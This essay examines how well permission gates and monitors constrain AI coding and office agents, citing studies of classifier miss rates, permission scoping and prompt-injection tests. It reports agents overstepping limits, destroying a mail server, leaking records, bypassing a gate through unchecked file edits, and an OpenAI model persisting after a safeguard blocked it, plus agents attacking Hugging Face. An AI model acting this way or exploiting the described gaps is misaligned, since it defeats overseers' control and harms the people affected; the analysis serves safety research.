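Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, and ten of them go beyond what the user authorised. At Anthropic's rates, the gate would block about 40 of the 9,990 authorised actions (0.4 percent) and about eight of the ten oversteps (it misses 17 percent). About five in six of its blocks would therefore be unnecessary. The chance that it catches all ten oversteps is 0.83¹⁰, or about 16 percent.

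The table extends this to more agents. Its last column assumes that one missed overstep in 1,000 causes a serious accident.

| Agents taking 10,000 actions each | False alarms | Missed oversteps | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.7 | 0.0017 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 170 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 400,000 | 17,000 | 17 |

Someone who works with one agent will probably never see a serious accident and may reasonably conclude that the gate works, but a company with 10,000 agents and the same gate would see 17 such accidents.

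More agents are being put behind this gate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the default for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

### Requests that leave the limits open

An independent test produced a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many targets they covered and how important the system was. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises cancelling one job, but the cluster also runs similarly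 named jobs that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule determined which targets each request authorised.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and more than half of them were unauthorised.

| Route | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits inside the project | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
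| **All actions** | **115 of 142 (81.0%)** | **22 of 111 (19.8%)** |

Ji and colleagues stress that their 81 percent doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, because the two tests used different tasks. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary programming, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in their requests.

The classifier never checks file edits inside the project, and in this test some of those files recorded the state of the jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the files instead, which bypassed the gate even though the agent wasn't trying to avoid it.

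Even the actions that reached the classifier were hard to judge, because it doesn't receive tool results and so can't check who owns a job. It seemed to rely partly on how sweeping a command looked. The classifier and the edit rule together missed 94.4 percent of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6 percent when the request covered the widest range, although the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. For requests about important systems, the gate caught somewhat more unauthorised actions but blocked 34.8 percent of authorised ones, compared with 9.2 percent for less important systems. Overall, the gate raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely only from 29.7 to 32.8 percent.

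The test used simulated systems, one agent model and one run per request, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. But vague requests are common in this sort of work, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents built on various models consistently overstepped when instructions left something open, so real oversteps may be concentrated in such requests. If half of the ten oversteps in the calculation came from vague requests, and the gate missed 81 percent of those, it would miss about five of the ten rather than 1.7.

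### Effects that a command's text doesn't reveal

A command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's build file lists under "clean". These usually delete temporary files, but they could delete the source code too. A gate that checks only the command can't distinguish these cases.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested gates on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks for also destroys a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. They also built a gate called Caper, which runs the command in a sealed container that can be restored from a snapshot. Caper gives a language model a short report of what changed, then keeps or undoes the result.

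Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harmful outcomes from 62.7 to 6.9 percent of the dangerous tasks. Caper also blocked fewer of their harmless counterparts, 2.0 percent instead of 3.9. Wu and colleagues used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and the classifier, so 62.7 percent isn't the rate Anthropic's customers would see. But Caper and the classifier used the same models, so the improvement came from letting Caper observe what the command did.

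Outside Claude Code, they also had the model predict a command's effects from the files it used. This left harm in only 3.9 percent of the dangerous tasks, but the predictions also led the gate to block 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. With observed effects instead, harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks, but the gate blocked only 1.0 percent of the twins.

This weakens the weak-wrapper branch for actions that a gate can test first. On the file store, a trial run would show which contracts a script deletes, even if the gate couldn't follow the script. But the gate still has to interpret the report. With a weaker model as the judge, using observed effects reduced blocked twins from 53.9 to 4.9 percent but raised harm from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. A program may also behave differently on its second run.

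Anthropic has since given its own classifier more context. The classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public before an upload. But an earlier version became worse at catching oversteps when Anthropic let it read the agent's messages and the tool results. The useful additions came from the system the agent was working on, not from the agent's own account of its work.

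### Written rules that no built-in control can enforce

Developers can write their own rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code passes to the core model as instructions. Claude Code also has built-in controls that apply whatever the core model outputs, such as permission rules and a sandbox that restricts which files and websites the agent can reach. Yan (2026) measured how many of the written rules such a control could enforce without extra code, in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*.

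Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 sentences that looked like rules. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules, and two security practitioners independently checked a sample. Only 4.4 percent of the rules had a matching control by the strictest standard, which required the control to cover the same action, target and conditions. Looser standards raised this to about 16 percent.

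A permission rule can block "npm publish", a command that releases software to the public, but no built-in control can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. Developers could write code to enforce some of the other rules, so plain code could enforce more than 4.4 percent. The files came from a search that ranks results by relevance, and Yan's method found only about two-thirds of the security rules in them.

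Most of these rules therefore work only if the core can and does follow them. They can still help. In one result that Yan cites, deleting one sentence about the limits of a task raised an agent's rate of out-of-scope actions from 0 to 17.1 percent. But neither the file nor the program shows which rules a control will enforce, so a developer can easily assume that a rule is enforced when it isn't.

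Another option is to give the agent only the permissions its task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small text classifier with 355 million parameters to choose those permissions from the task description. On 100 invented office tasks, it was about as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9 percent of the unnecessary risk, weighted by how dangerous each permission was, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 percent. These figures count every permission removed, including some the agent needed. The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 percent of the tasks, above the 10 percent maximum Noyan had set in advance.

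Noyan concludes that a classifier like this doesn't have to grow with the agent it supervises. This would keep *R(c)* flat in the simple model of the dilemma, because the classifier never has to understand the core's plans. But an agent that cleans up the file store needs permission to delete files, and the classifier doesn't control which files the agent then deletes.

### The same operation, permitted and forbidden

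A gate has to distinguish permitted uses of an operation from forbidden ones. For example, a customer-service agent may issue a refund with a manager's authorization, but not after the manager withdraws it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios of this kind, each with two permitted and two forbidden versions. The operation is the same in all four versions, so a gate that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong.

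Of eight guardrails tested on 160 versions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard judged every version correctly. Qwen3Guard, which screens for harmful content rather than missing permission, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

Jing and colleagues gave these guardrails the written policy and written evidence of permission, while auto mode's classifier had to infer permission from the conversation. This suggests that much of the trouble in the test by Ji and colleagues came from missing information rather than a lack of intelligence, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

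A count of blocked operations can be misleading. One guardrail built on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B let through none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because the guardrail's answers were in a form it couldn't read. The same guardrail completed only ten of the 80 lawful operations.

The study also shows that an extra layer can block many lawful requests. On 1,215 further requests from public examples of access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer removed the wrong approval but blocked another 171 lawful requests. Together, the two refused 181 of 767 lawful requests, nearly a quarter.

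### Comparing the gate with people and with the core's own training

Auto mode's misses matter less if a person approving each action would have missed more. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming tasks in a prepared environment, where one permission prompt in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

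Adding a person to the gate would have helped very little here. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If their errors had been independent of the gate's, they would have caught about 16. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests, so human attention may be more useful for reviewing plans.

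Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The people who chose each mode may have been doing different work, and neither figure includes harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

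Inside Anthropic, the gate has stopped some actions that would have been damaging. One agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machine environments and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to grant full administrative control.

A wrapper can also seem more effective than it is because its core already behaves well. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try each of 72 attacks ten times. The attacks plant instructions in material the agent reads, and the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

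| Agent | Without a gate | With a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Anthropic's models resisted almost all the attacks themselves, which left Claude Code's gate little to stop. Codex's gate stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol with a gate was still far easier to mislead than Anthropic's models without one. In this test, the choice of core mattered more than the gate, which weakens the hope that developers could leave the core unaligned. But OpenAI released a new version of its gate shortly afterwards, and Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

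### Agents without a safety gate

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when agents have a scaffold but nobody approves their actions. Shapira's team ran six agents on a live chat server for two weeks in February 2026. Two were built on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers interacted with them; some made ordinary requests and others tried to cause trouble.

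The study records ten failures. One agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret it was keeping for someone other than its owner. It also gave 124 email records to a person with no right to them and handed control to a stranger it had accepted as its owner. Another agent refused to share private financial and medical details but later sent them.

It also records six cases in which the agents behaved well. The agent that destroyed its mail server also rejected more than 14 attempts to plant instructions and refused to send email under a false name. Another refused to alter personal data. When a researcher made the same suspicious request to two agents, one warned the other, and they agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to.

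Shapira's team concludes that the agents had no stable understanding of who was in charge, and that confident or persistent people could change their view. A very simple wrapper could help here, because plain code can check which account a message came from, however confident the message sounds. That code couldn't have judged whether destroying a mail server was a reasonable way to keep a secret, but a rule requiring the owner's approval for irreversible actions would have stopped the agent from doing it.

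Good outcomes can also hide poor judgement. Two agents correctly rejected someone impersonating their owner, but their method of verifying the owner's identity was circular. Judged by outcome alone, this is a success, even though the same method could fail next time.

### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

A gate that checks one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which the company was using internally on a limited basis. In one case, the model published its results on a public website although its instructions restricted it to an internal channel. In another, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted, and it kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. Earlier models had usually stopped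 when blocked, and existing tests hadn't revealed the new model's persistence.

OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the agent seems to be getting around one of the user's limits, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user, who decides whether it should continue. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which improved its behavior. The monitor was one layer around a model that OpenAI was also trying to align, as in Herd's design.

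Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gave no rates. It judged all the misses to be low severity. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end in its environment, and the command did no damage only because it timed out.

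By 20 July, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. But it had changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so it's unclear from this record how much the monitor contributed. OpenAI had made the first version deliberately conservative and was adjusting it to interrupt people less, which could weaken it, although OpenAI says it is trying to avoid this.

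A far more serious failure came to light that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. The calculation for 10,000 actions spreads oversteps evenly across agents, but in this case hundreds of agents took part in the same one.

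In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* called for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training, citing this incident and early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company would have had little reason to pause if monitoring alone could keep a model safe.

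In all these cases, people could work out what an agent had done and whether it was wrong. OpenAI's staff could rate the severity of the actions that the monitor missed, and Ji and colleagues could write down which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel. The dilemma is about actions that people can't judge even afterwards. If a wrapper missed one of those, people might not record an incident. A wrapper around a more capable core could therefore have no recorded failures either because it works or because people no longer recognise its failures.
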